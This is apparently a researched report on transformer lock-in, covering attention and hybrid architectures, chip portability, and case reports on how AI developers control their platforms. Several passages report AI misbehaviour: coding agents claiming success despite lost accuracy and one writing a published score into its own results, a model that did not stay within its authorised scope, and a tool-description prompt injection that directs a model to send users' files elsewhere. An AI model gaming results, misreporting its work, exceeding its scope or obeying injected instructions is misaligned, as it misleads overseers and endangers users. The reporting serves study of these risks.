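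Rapid competition among transformers could make it harder for such a system to enter the market. Du estimates that the price of cheap models has halved about every 1.1 years, though the trend fits the data poorly and the most expensive models don't follow it. If the trend continued, a new architecture that matched today's price but took three years to reach the market would cost six to seven times as much as its rivals when it arrived. Customers who change models every few months could choose it, but most would do so only if they valued its safety enough to pay the difference.

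## Technical record: how easily the transformer can be replaced

Customers can use a different kind of network through their existing interface, but only if a developer has built one that works well. How hard it is to build one depends on what a transformer does, which chips it runs on, and how much software people have written for it.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer turns each fragment of text, or token, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Its distinctive part is attention, which lets the list for one token draw on earlier tokens. In "Anna lent Ben her bike and he broke it", the list for "it" should draw on the list for "bike".

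An attention layer multiplies each token's list by three learned tables of numbers (matrices) to produce a query, a key and a value. It then computes

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and each token's output is the average of the values with those weights. In the example, a trained network might give "bike" most of the weight for "it".

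Nearly all of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication. Multiplying a list of 4,096 numbers by a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 17 million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. A graphics processor has thousands of small arithmetic units that can do these multiplications in parallel. Older language models mostly used recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time because each step needs the result of the previous one. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a passage at once, which uses much more of the chip's capacity.

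Long texts, however, require a lot of computation and memory. With n tokens, attention makes about n²/2 comparisons, which is 500,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens and 5 billion for one of 100,000. The system also has to keep every earlier token's key and value in memory while it writes.

The main alternatives, state-space layers and linear attention, replace this growing record with a memory of fixed size. In the simplest linear attention, the memory is a matrix S, and each new token adds its value v and key k to it in the form vkᵀ. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, the entries eventually blur together. A newer layer called Gated DeltaNet writes only a correction:

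S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ.

Sk is the value that the memory already returns for key k, and β sets the size of the correction. The full version also lets old entries fade. Computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but a memory of fixed size can't hold every detail of a very long text.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The process reinforces itself. Ideas that can be tested quickly on existing chips produce good results first. Researchers then write software for them, and chip makers design the next generation of chips for the work their customers already do. A different idea may now look worse even if it would do better on chips designed for it. Hooker's examples include capsule networks, an image-recognition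 design that ran poorly on existing chips.

This resembles Arthur's model, except that part of the accumulated advantage is in the chips. Hardware takes two to three years to develop, according to Yazdanbakhsh (2025) in *Beyond Moore's Law*, while machine-learning methods can change within weeks or months. Anyone whose design needs a new chip must therefore persuade somebody to fund the chip years before they can test the design at full scale.

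Yazdanbakhsh, who works at Google DeepMind, worries that chips tuned for transformers could push other designs aside. But he points out that such chips may soon be outdated if transformers change, which gives chip makers a reason to keep their products flexible. Researchers can influence chip makers too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write software for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which would help create a market for it.

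In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) makes the stronger claim that graphics processors made the transformer "the path of least resistance rather than the principled choice". Part of his evidence is that convolutional networks, whose structure suits images, learned to recognise them from much less data than later designs needed. This shows that a specialised structure can save data, but not that the transformer would lose to another language model on equal terms.

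### The cost of moving to other chips

Most AI researchers write their programs for Nvidia's graphics processors, using Nvidia's CUDA software. *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that show how uneven the support for other chips is. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, made up 18.2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but only 4.2% of the code released with machine-learning papers in 2024 used JAX, the programming framework commonly used on TPUs.

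To measure what happens when researchers change chips, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, sampled just over 60 functions from each of three popular frameworks and ran each function's own tests on a graphics processor and a TPU. In PyTorch, the most widely used framework in research, 44% of the functions failed some or all of their tests on the TPU. Of those that ran on both chips, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. The 20 most-used functions failed as often as the rest. In JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, only 3% of the functions failed.

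A complete program may slow down less than these tests suggest, because a TPU's software compiles code before running it and can combine many operations. The tests also used 2022 and 2023 versions of the frameworks.

Engineers have tried to make CUDA programs portable without rewriting them by hand. *HPCTransCompile* (2025) describes AMD's ROCm, which closely resembles CUDA, and HIPIFY, a tool that translates CUDA code for it. *HetGPU* (2025) reports running one compiled program on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Tenstorrent. That program contained ten short routines, such as adding two lists of numbers, so it was much simpler than the software that trains a large model.

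AI agents now do much of this work more cheaply. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) had Claude Code move ten research projects from an Nvidia chip to a TPU while keeping them in PyTorch. Eight still achieved their purpose, or at least matched the original program's results, and three of those eight also trained faster and more cheaply. The agent's work cost between $2 and $23 per project, and people had to step in 2.4 times on average.

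Of 70 attempts, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. In a separate test on four chips, the program finished normally and the agent reported success, but accuracy had fallen from 86.53% to 84.89%. A software library had limited the size of each chip's corrections to the model before averaging them instead of after. An error like this would be much harder to find in a training run on thousands of chips.

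Cai and colleagues gave agents a harder task, rewriting 20 PyTorch projects in JAX and moving them to TPUs. Claude Opus 5 succeeded with 15, at an average of $123 per success. The other six agents succeeded with between one and nine. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded with eight for less than $5 each. AI reviewers rejected 56 of the 102 results that reached the target score, some of them for cheating. One agent, for example, had written the published score into its own results.

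Human programmers are also making the move easier. In October 2026, Google and Meta released TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch programs use TPUs more directly. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, a TPU running TorchTPU trained a small model 1.86 times as fast as an Nvidia L4, one of Nvidia's cheaper chips, at 25% lower cost and with almost the same accuracy.

Somebody also has to write kernels for a new architecture, the short programs that tell a chip how to carry out each operation. Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelGenBench* that Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 wrote correct kernels for 87% of 210 operations on an Nvidia chip. It succeeded on only 68% of the specialised operations from a popular program for running language models, and these operations are the closest to what a new architecture would need. It succeeded on 94% of the operations from Nvidia's own mathematics library,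 but its kernels ran at about half the speed of Nvidia's.

Results also worsened on less common chips. One specialised agent's success rate fell from 87% on Nvidia's chip to 25% on a chip from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. AI agents can therefore help test a new design, but they may not make it fast enough to compete.

### How much investment depends on transformers

Cai and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had the equivalent of 20.9 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Replacing the transformer would not necessarily make these chips worthless, because graphics processors and TPUs can run any network that consists mainly of matrix multiplication. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers, describes modern chips as exceptionally good at matrix multiplication and a few supporting operations. Spending on these chips therefore favours a broad family of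 designs that includes the transformer.

In 2024 the American start-up Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers. Its buyers would lose most of their investment if the transformer were replaced, so widespread use of such chips would make lock-in much more likely.

### Models that replace most of their attention layers

Several developers have already built large hybrid models, which replace most of the full-attention layers with newer kinds and keep a few. Many of these models use only some of their parameters (learned numbers) for each token. The parameters used for each token are labeled "active" in the table.

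| Model family | Developer | Parameters | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zamba2 | Zyphra | 1.2 to 7 billion | State-space layers, with shared attention at 6 of 38 to 13 of 81 positions |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | 48 billion (3 billion active) | Linear attention in most layers |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | Up to 397 billion | Three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | 31.6 billion (3.2 billion active) | State-space layers with a few attention layers |
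| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 120 billion (12 billion active) | As above |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 550 billion (55 billion active) | As above |

The details of the first three come mostly from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), and the size of the largest from *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Nvidia profits more than any other company from current chips, and its own models no longer use the standard transformer. Its hybrids run on the same chips, so it loses nothing by changing the architecture.

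The main benefit is that long texts take less memory and computing time. Only a quarter of Qwen3.5's layers store a key and value for every token, so the stored keys and values take up about a quarter of the memory they would if every layer stored them. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), linear attention is faster than full attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens or more. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Nvidia claims that its hybrids process more text per second than comparable models and can handle up to a million tokens at once.

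It is harder to tell whether hybrids are as accurate. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia reports better average results than other leading public models, but those models also differed in their training data. Zang and colleagues' tests have the same problem. With Claude Code as the agent software, the hybrid Qwen3.5-27B wrote correct kernels for 62% of the operations, compared with 49% for MiniMax M2.5, from a series that uses full attention, and 87% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the models answered in one attempt without the agent software, the figures were 7%, 2% and 41%. Differences in training could easily explain all of these gaps.

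People are also building on hybrids. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes adapting Nemotron 3 Super for Welsh and for British institutions. Outsiders can't tell what share of all AI use runs on hybrids, because the companies that make the leading closed models seldom publish their network designs.

Hybrids still contain some full attention because it helps the model recall details. According to *What Broke & Why*, three teams independently arrived at a ratio of about three linear layers to one full-attention layer. A ratio of one to one wasted memory, while seven to one made recall worse. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the linear layers help form the query and the full-attention layers look up the answer.

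*What Broke & Why* calls the linear layers the backbone of Qwen3.5 because removing them raised the model's perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, more than 35,000-fold. Removing the attention layers raised it about 82-fold. However, the first test removed three times as many layers as the second, and neither test shows how well a model would do if developers trained it without those layers from the start.

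The newer layers also cause engineering problems. The linear layers in Qwen3.5 needed a special kernel that crashed one team's training runs. Speculative decoding, in which a system drafts several tokens with little compute and then checks them together, gave little benefit. Engineers have had years to remove such problems from ordinary transformers.

### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax adopted a hybrid early and then gave it up. Its MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, had 456 billion parameters and used full attention in only one of every eight layers. M2, released that October, used full attention in every layer. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* gives its size as 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active for each token.

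MiniMax (2025) gave two reasons for the decision in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The first was quality. Small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but larger ones were worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means connecting clues from different parts of a long text. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* also reports this finding. The second was that the software for training and running more efficient kinds of attention was less mature. As MiniMax points out, a commercial model has to work in many situations and with a very complicated set of supporting tools.

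The quality problem may have come from the mix of layers. MiniMax's earlier model had seven efficient-attention layers for each full-attention layer, the ratio that *What Broke & Why* associates with poor recall. Shared benchmarks hid a weakness of the new design in this case. They could also hide its strengths if developers chose them because transformers did well on them.

tscholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, objected to readers who concluded that efficient attention was dead, since MiniMax had not claimed this. His team was building hybrids, so he had a stake in the question, but MiniMax's next step supports him. By May 2026 it was preparing M3, which uses sparse attention, a method that compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

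Within about 16 months, MiniMax released a hybrid model, returned to full attention and prepared to leave it again. A developer facing very high switching costs could hardly have changed course this often. But all three designs ran on similar chips and had much else in common.

### Text diffusion and converted models

Most language models write one token after another. A text diffusion model starts with a passage of masked or scrambled tokens and fills in many of them at once, improving the result over several rounds. LLaDA, which Chinese researchers released in 2025, has 8 billion parameters, and its developers report results close to those of Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. Inception Labs, an American company, sells a diffusion model for programming called Mercury, which the company says generates more than 1,000 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100.

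Yazdanbakhsh names text diffusion as an idea that might be better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware. Mercury's speed suggests that existing chips are less of an obstacle than he feared. LLaDA and Mercury also still use a transformer network, and differ from standard language models in how developers train it and how it produces text.

A developer may not have to train a successor from scratch. *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024) describes how researchers turned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 into a hybrid. They reused weights from its attention layers in new state-space layers, then trained the hybrid to imitate the original. A version that kept a quarter of the attention layers did about as well as the original in tests of conversation. The conversion took about 20 billion tokens of training, whereas Meta had used some 15 trillion for the original, about 750 times as many.

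Larger models are harder to convert without loss. A method called LoLCATs replaced the full attention in a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. On a test of general knowledge, it closed about 78% of the gap that earlier methods with the same computing budget had left between the converted model and the original. Research continues in papers such as *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026). Developers have also converted ordinary language models into text diffusion models, including Ant Group's LLaDA2.0, which has 100 billion parameters.

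Converting a trained model to a new architecture makes lock-in less likely because the money spent on training the old model also helps to produce the new one. But the new model learns to behave like the old one. If a design is safer because of how developers train it from the start, using conversion instead would lose some of that advantage.

### Three explanations for the transformer's persistence

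The transformer may persist because it is the better design, because it benefits from years of investment, or because nobody has tried the alternatives at a large enough scale. Simply comparing today's products can't distinguish between these explanations.

Suppose a new network needs 20% less arithmetic than a transformer to reach the same accuracy, but uses only 30% of a chip's capacity, while the transformer uses 50% because engineers have tuned its software. If the transformer takes 100 days to train, the new network takes 133 days on the same chips (100 × 0.8 × 50/30). A developer comparing costs will keep the transformer, even though the new network needs less arithmetic. If engineers raised the new network's use of the chip to 40%, the two would take equally long to train, and at 50% the new network would take only 80 days.

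For a fair test, researchers would train several sizes of each design on the same data, matching the number of parameters at each size and spending equal effort on tuning. They would measure accuracy against the amount of computation and, separately, against financial cost. They would also need to choose the benchmarks in advance and include hard ones, such as multi-hop reasoning.

- If the transformer is better, it should be more accurate for the same amount of arithmetic, and its lead should not shrink as the models grow.
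- If accumulated investment explains its position, the alternative should match it for the same arithmetic but cost more money. The extra cost should fall as engineers improve the software.
- If the alternatives have only lacked a large trial, small tests will leave the matter open, and the large models should do better than expected.

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) comes close to this method. It trained versions of a hybrid with 31.6 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. The attention layers and training recipe stayed the same while the recurrent layers changed, with a slight adjustment to another part to keep the sizes equal. But every version was a hybrid, so the experiment compares possible replacements with one another and not with a full transformer. The training runs were also much smaller than those of leading developers, who use tens of trillions of tokens, and MiniMax's experience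 shows that small tests can miss a weakness.

On present evidence, a lack of large trials is no longer a reason for developers to avoid hybrids. Some full attention appears to be valuable for recalling details, but the growing use of hybrids suggests that not every layer needs it. Investment in software also helps the transformer, as MiniMax's account and the training crashes show, but it hasn't stopped large companies from moving to hybrids. It is less clear whether designs without any attention can replace the transformer, because the best-known examples are much smaller, such as Falcon Mamba with 7 billion parameters. There is almost no large-scale evidence on designs that don't rely on matrix multiplication.

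### How much of the present system a successor would keep

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even a major new design would probably share much with today's systems, very likely including neural networks and probably deep learning. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer was invented in 2017, but developers spent most of that time building larger models. The computing power for large models now exists, so a company willing to bet on a new design could scale it up quickly.

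The essay also estimates how soon such a design might arrive. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t years will last at least x more with probability t/(t + x). The transformer has lasted nine years, so it has a 75% chance (9/12) of lasting three more, which leaves a 25% chance of an equally important advance within that time. For an advance as large as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. These figures depend heavily on which advances count. The essay's list includes the reasoning models of 2024, and an advance of that size would have a 25% chance of arriving within eight months.

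If the essay is right, current investment in chips is only a weak barrier to the next architecture, because its developers would use the same chips. But the essay predicts that leading companies won't risk new designs while transformers keep improving with scale, and that when improvement stops, they will try proposals they already have. A design whose main advantage was safety might therefore wait for years, because the companies would be looking for greater capability.

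A safety-motivated design might also keep less of the present system. For example, a developer might want an AI agent to prove that each action obeys a written set of rules before taking it. Searching for proofs involves many small decisions that depend on one another, which suits ordinary processors better than graphics processors. Keeping a transformer to suggest proofs and adding only a checker would be fairly cheap. Replacing the whole network with explicit, readable rules would be much more expensive, because existing models, training methods and kernels would be of little use.

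Nobody has shown that a safer design must depart so far from the present one. If one did, and it could use only 5% of a graphics processor's capacity compared with a transformer's 50%, it would need ten times as many chips to do the same amount of arithmetic in the same time. AI agents could help write its software, but someone would still have to pay for a new chip and wait two to three years for it.

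## Case reports: how AI developers have used control of their platforms

A developer that has built a new kind of neural network also decides who may use it and when to withdraw the old one. It can use this control to move all its users at once, or to keep them away from someone else's better product. The recent cases involve changes of model, supplier or standard rather than architecture, but they give some idea of how developers use this control and how far users can resist it.

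### Moving everyone to a new model

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. The switch didn't require anyone to rebuild anything or agree on a date. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that this was the longest run of any model since the original ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

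Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts that 381 accounts published in the first nine days. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or similar practical uses, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Relatively few people talked of moving to another company's model, and some felt that their companion could not exist on any model but GPT-4o. Of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also contained demands for rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of the others. People may therefore have objected partly to having no choice, although only 31 posts used such words. The posts Lai analysed, like the 61,846 that Wu collected up to March 2026, come only from people who used the protest's hashtag, so we can't infer from them how many users minded.

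OpenAI (2026) justified the second retirement by pointing out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure probably understates demand, because only paying subscribers could choose the model. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers, which is still a small minority.

Emotional attachment is a barrier to switching that a compatible interface does not reduce, and it may be strongest for the models that most need replacing. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made it excessively flattering. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern.

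OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. If that is right, OpenAI's control of its platform sped up the move to a safer model, and the protest delayed its completion by about six months. The protest also changed later models. OpenAI says that users' feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which give users more control over the models' warmth and enthusiasm. Much of this may just be better service, but a developer that wins users back by restoring an old model's manner could also restore some of that model's risks.

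OpenAI also found a way to move users off a model it still offered. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could pass sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model from the one the user had selected. This method lets an owner replace a model first in the uses it considers most dangerous. But an owner could also use it to save money, and users can't easily check why a switch happened.

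Companies that reach the models through OpenAI's API had more time. OpenAI announced no API changes when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but four days later it removed the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version that Wu found still available dated from November 2024. OpenAI also kept GPT-5.1 in the API after retiring it from ChatGPT in March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and did the same with GPT-5.5 in October. Large organisations that use ChatGPT can switch on some older models for a limited time, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

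OpenAI thus moved users quickly when they had little software to rebuild and more slowly when they had a lot. This is considerate to business customers, but an unsafe model could therefore stay in use longest in automated systems, where nobody reads most of its answers. Its owner could also withdraw it from the API, but that might break customers' products and lose their trust.

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o only because it had never published the model's weights. If it had, other people would have kept copies and could still run them. Publishing weights may reassure early users about future prices, as advance licensing does in Choi and Thum's model, but it also prevents anyone from withdrawing the model if it proves unsafe.

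### Cutting off a rival's tool

Windsurf is a code editor that lets programmers use models from several companies. In spring 2025, news organisations reported that OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic did not give Windsurf direct access to its new Claude 4 models in May, and in early June it cut most of Windsurf's capacity for older Claude models with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers.

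Programmers could still use Claude in Windsurf if they had their own account with Anthropic, but this was less convenient and often more expensive. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought Windsurf and announced that Windsurf again had full access to Claude. Windsurf's access had changed with its expected owner, and nothing suggests that safety had much to do with the decision to limit access or the decision to restore it.

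OpenAI gave a reason related to safety when it decided to cut off Cursor. SpaceX, which already owned the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company intended to end Cursor's access on 12 November, the latest date its contract allowed, and would not supply any new models in the meantime, including its forthcoming Astra. OpenAI said that Elon Musk's companies had broken its terms before, and that it had to make sure customers used a model as capable as Astra within those terms.

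OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Cursor competes with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and IDC expected Codex to gain from the decision (*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding*, 2026). Cursor had also developed Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI unit. In the terms of Besanson's model, OpenAI was supplying an essential input to a rival that had just acquired a supplier of its own.

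The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that it set no new end date. The companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Even under the original plan, programmers could have used their own API accounts at standard prices.

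According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement contains stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their output, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI may have obtained the safeguards it wanted by threatening to cut off access, or it may have decided that it needed the sales. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's suggestion that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed either motive, and the published details of the safeguards are too vague to show whether they reduced any risk.

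For some weeks or months, each refusal mainly affected whose models were easiest to use in one editor, and neither moved programmers to a safer kind of model. Similar decisions could do more harm to a safer architecture. If its owner kept it out of rivals' popular tools, programmers would be slower to try it. An established company could also buy those tools and exclude the newcomer's model.

The law gives customers little protection here. European rules make it easier for a customer to leave a cloud provider, but The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that they don't help a customer whose provider stops supplying it. A rule that forced every developer to supply every tool would have a drawback too, since a developer sometimes has good reason to refuse a dangerous model to a customer it can't supervise.

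### Holding back a new model

In September 2026 OpenAI used control of its platform to keep users on an existing model. It shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Here the owner judged that the later technology was not ready, and its ability to delay everyone's move was useful. Most writers on lock-in assume instead that the later technology is the safer one. The case is closer to avoiding excess momentum than to excess inertia. Customers did not need to understand the test results or agree among themselves to wait, and no individual user could take the risk on everyone else's behalf.

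But the decision bound only OpenAI. On 30 September Google announced its own new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first, so customers unwilling to wait for OpenAI could turn to another developer. The announcement is not evidence that Argon has the same fault or that Google was taking advantage of the delay. If Goldstein and Salib are right that other developers match the best model after about six months, one company's restraint will delay a dangerous capability by months unless others also hold back.

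A company's willingness to wait also depends on what it loses by waiting. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only the extra revenue from the newer model. A start-up whose first product failed the same test would have nothing else to sell. The decision to wait gave OpenAI time to repair the model or look for a different design, but did not by itself bring a safer architecture any closer.

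### Standards and libraries that many companies share

Control over a shared standard has a different effect, because its owner can't replace other people's software. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to tools and data. The first version had no standard way for a tool's server to check who was calling it. Anthropic and its collaborators added a check in March 2025 and strengthened it in June so that servers could more reliably reject access tokens issued for a different service, but using the check remained optional.

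Another weakness was harder to fix. A model's information about a tool comes from a description that the tool's maker supplies. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could hide instructions in such a description, such as to send the user's private files elsewhere, while the user saw only a harmless summary. Checking the caller's identity doesn't prevent this, because the user has approved the tool. The problem comes partly from the present architecture, in which a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text.

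The protocol spread before anyone had finished securing it, as early software platforms did in Anderson's account. OpenAI announced support for it in March 2025, the same month as its first major security fix. As with the internet's protocols, an improved specification protected only users whose tools and applications adopted it.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. This makes Anthropic less likely to change the protocol to favour Claude, and so reduces vendor lock-in. It also gives rivals more reason to build on a standard designed for language models. A safer architecture could use thousands of existing tools if it worked with the protocol as it is, but if it needed strict, machine-readable permissions, its developers would have to persuade the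 foundation to add them and then toolmakers to supply them.

The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promises to leave it open. Hugging Face hosts AI models and maintains the widely used Transformers software library. Despite its name, the library also runs hybrids and other designs. Outsiders can try a new architecture much more easily once the library supports it.

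Nvidia has little reason to protect the transformer as such, since its own recent models are hybrids. It has more reason to make new designs run best on its chips. It could do this while keeping the library open, by having its engineers optimise the library for Nvidia's chips first and leaving support for Google's or AMD's to volunteers. Architectures that suit Nvidia's chips might then spread faster, and those that need a different chip would face another obstacle. It is too early to tell whether Nvidia will keep its promise. A fair test would compare how soon new models work on each company's chips before and after the purchase.

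### Moving memories and reaching users

Some companies have made it easier to switch assistants. In October 2025 Anthropic began letting Claude's users import what another assistant had stored about them, such as their job, projects and preferred style, and export Claude's memories for use elsewhere. The user asks the old assistant to write out what it has stored and gives the text to the new one. A successor with a completely different neural network could read the same text, so this kind of memory does little to lock in an architecture.

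The text doesn't include the old model's manner, which many of the #Keep4o protesters wanted, and it may omit most of the detail in a year of conversations. Companies also gain more from helping customers join than from helping them leave. Wu cites Engels (2016), who found that a right to move one's data reduces dependence on a platform but that its effect on competition varies with the kind of market. A new company without a trusted product gains little when customers can bring their memories with them.

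Newcomers also need a way to reach people. In October 2025, Meta announced new terms for businesses on WhatsApp that would exclude other companies' general-purpose AI assistants starting in January 2026, while Meta's own assistant stayed. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated. In February 2026, the European Commission told Meta that it intended to impose a similar temporary measure, and in March Meta offered to admit rivals in Europe for a year if they paid a fee.

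These interim steps don't settle whether Meta broke the law. They protect any rival assistant, safe or unsafe. But they could help a safer successor whose maker has no messaging service of its own, because that company could offer the assistant inside an application that people already use. A high fee could still keep out a small company.

### Building lock-in above the model

The cases so far could be isolated disputes or part of a general strategy. In *Up the Stack* (August 2026), Narayanan and Kapur argued that AI companies have a strong reason to create more lock-in. The leading companies' models are similar, and customers who use them through an API can switch easily. Firms that sell the same product undercut each other to win customers until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more request, a result economists call the Bertrand paradox. That price leaves nothing to pay for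 training the model or building the data centres.

Narayanan and Kapur support the theory with six older industries, including railways, electricity and aviation. The companies that built the infrastructure usually earned little, while those that used it did well. Airlines, for instance, typically keep only 2 to 4% of their revenue as profit. Business software companies, by contrast, have had gross margins of 75% or more for decades, because software is cheap to copy and customers find it hard to switch. Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect AI companies to become more like software companies by selling finished products, assistants built into a firm's records, and eventually "digital workers".

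One of their calculations exaggerates the pressure. They assume companies must recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment over five years from a net margin of 5%, which would take annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. But net profit is what remains after subtracting depreciation, the share of the equipment's cost charged to each year. A company with any net profit is already covering that cost, so it needs far less revenue. The argument about competition doesn't depend on this figure.

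Their essay describes five ways in which a company could keep its customers, most of which still face serious obstacles.

| Way of keeping customers | Example | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory, documents and working methods | OpenAI's Company Knowledge and Anthropic's Claude Cowork | Much of the data sits in other suppliers' systems, such as Salesforce and SAP |
| Products that others build on the platform | OpenAI's GPT store and plugins for Claude | The store was unsuccessful, and the plugins create little dependence |
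| Contracts and bundles | Prepaid credits, or Copilot inside Microsoft 365 | Large buyers can demand portability, and only some companies have other software to bundle |
| Skills and attachment | The protest over GPT-4o | OpenAI still retired the model six months later |
| Charging for results | A fee for each customer complaint that an agent resolves | Results are hard to measure, and both sides can manipulate them |

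The boldest example is Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. Narayanan and Kapur regard it as perhaps the first major product designed to act like a digital worker. An agent that had worked with every team for two years would know many things that nobody had written down. Unless the company could transfer that knowledge, it might find the agent harder to replace than any program it had bought. This is a forecast about a new product, though, and Narayanan and Kapur expect businesses to resist such dependence.

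Other writers disagree about where the profit will go. Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo expect it to go to chip and data-centre owners and to the firms that fit AI into customers' work, not to model developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks that scarce computing power will keep developers' margins high, which would reduce their need for lock-in. Mihir Kshirsagar, Narayanan's colleague at Princeton, blames regulation for the low profits of railways and electricity companies. He sees alliances between AI developers and cloud companies, such as Anthropic's with Amazon, as the main route to lock-in.

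Lisk's estimates suggest that customers don't treat all models as interchangeable, and most executives in IBM's survey thought switching would be difficult. These findings are some evidence that models differ more than Narayanan and Kapur assume, in which case developers can earn a profit from the models themselves. But the executives' answers also fit the view that businesses are already becoming attached to what surrounds the model.

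Lock-in to the software built on top of a model could make it easier for a developer to introduce a new architecture to its own customers. If an insurer's agent keeps its memory and permissions with one developer, that developer may be able to replace the underlying network without the insurer having to move anything, much as OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to GPT-5. The developer decides whether to make the change, and gains from it only if customers will pay more, the new system costs less to run, or the old one exposes it to liability.

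An independent company with a safer architecture would have a harder time. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a technology's owner sells at a loss first and recovers the money later. If competition keeps the price of API access close to cost, an independent company can't do this unless customers will pay extra for safety. It would also have to build its own applications, contracts and sales force, or license the design to an established developer. Narayanan and Kapur recommend that governments set standards for portability and for connecting different products before companies become too dependent to use them. The most useful of these for a new architecture would let customers move an agent's memory, permissions and unfinished work to a system that operates differently.

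## Safety comparisons: whether successors would be safer than today's systems

Rules that let customers move their agents would help any successor, safe or dangerous. Lock-in to today's AI architecture harms safety only if it keeps out something safer, and researchers disagree about whether it would. Some believe much safer designs already exist in outline and need time and money. Others consider today's language models safer than whatever is likely to replace them. Still others think safety depends mostly on training, permissions and deployment, so developers can fix the systems people already use.

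### Scientist AI

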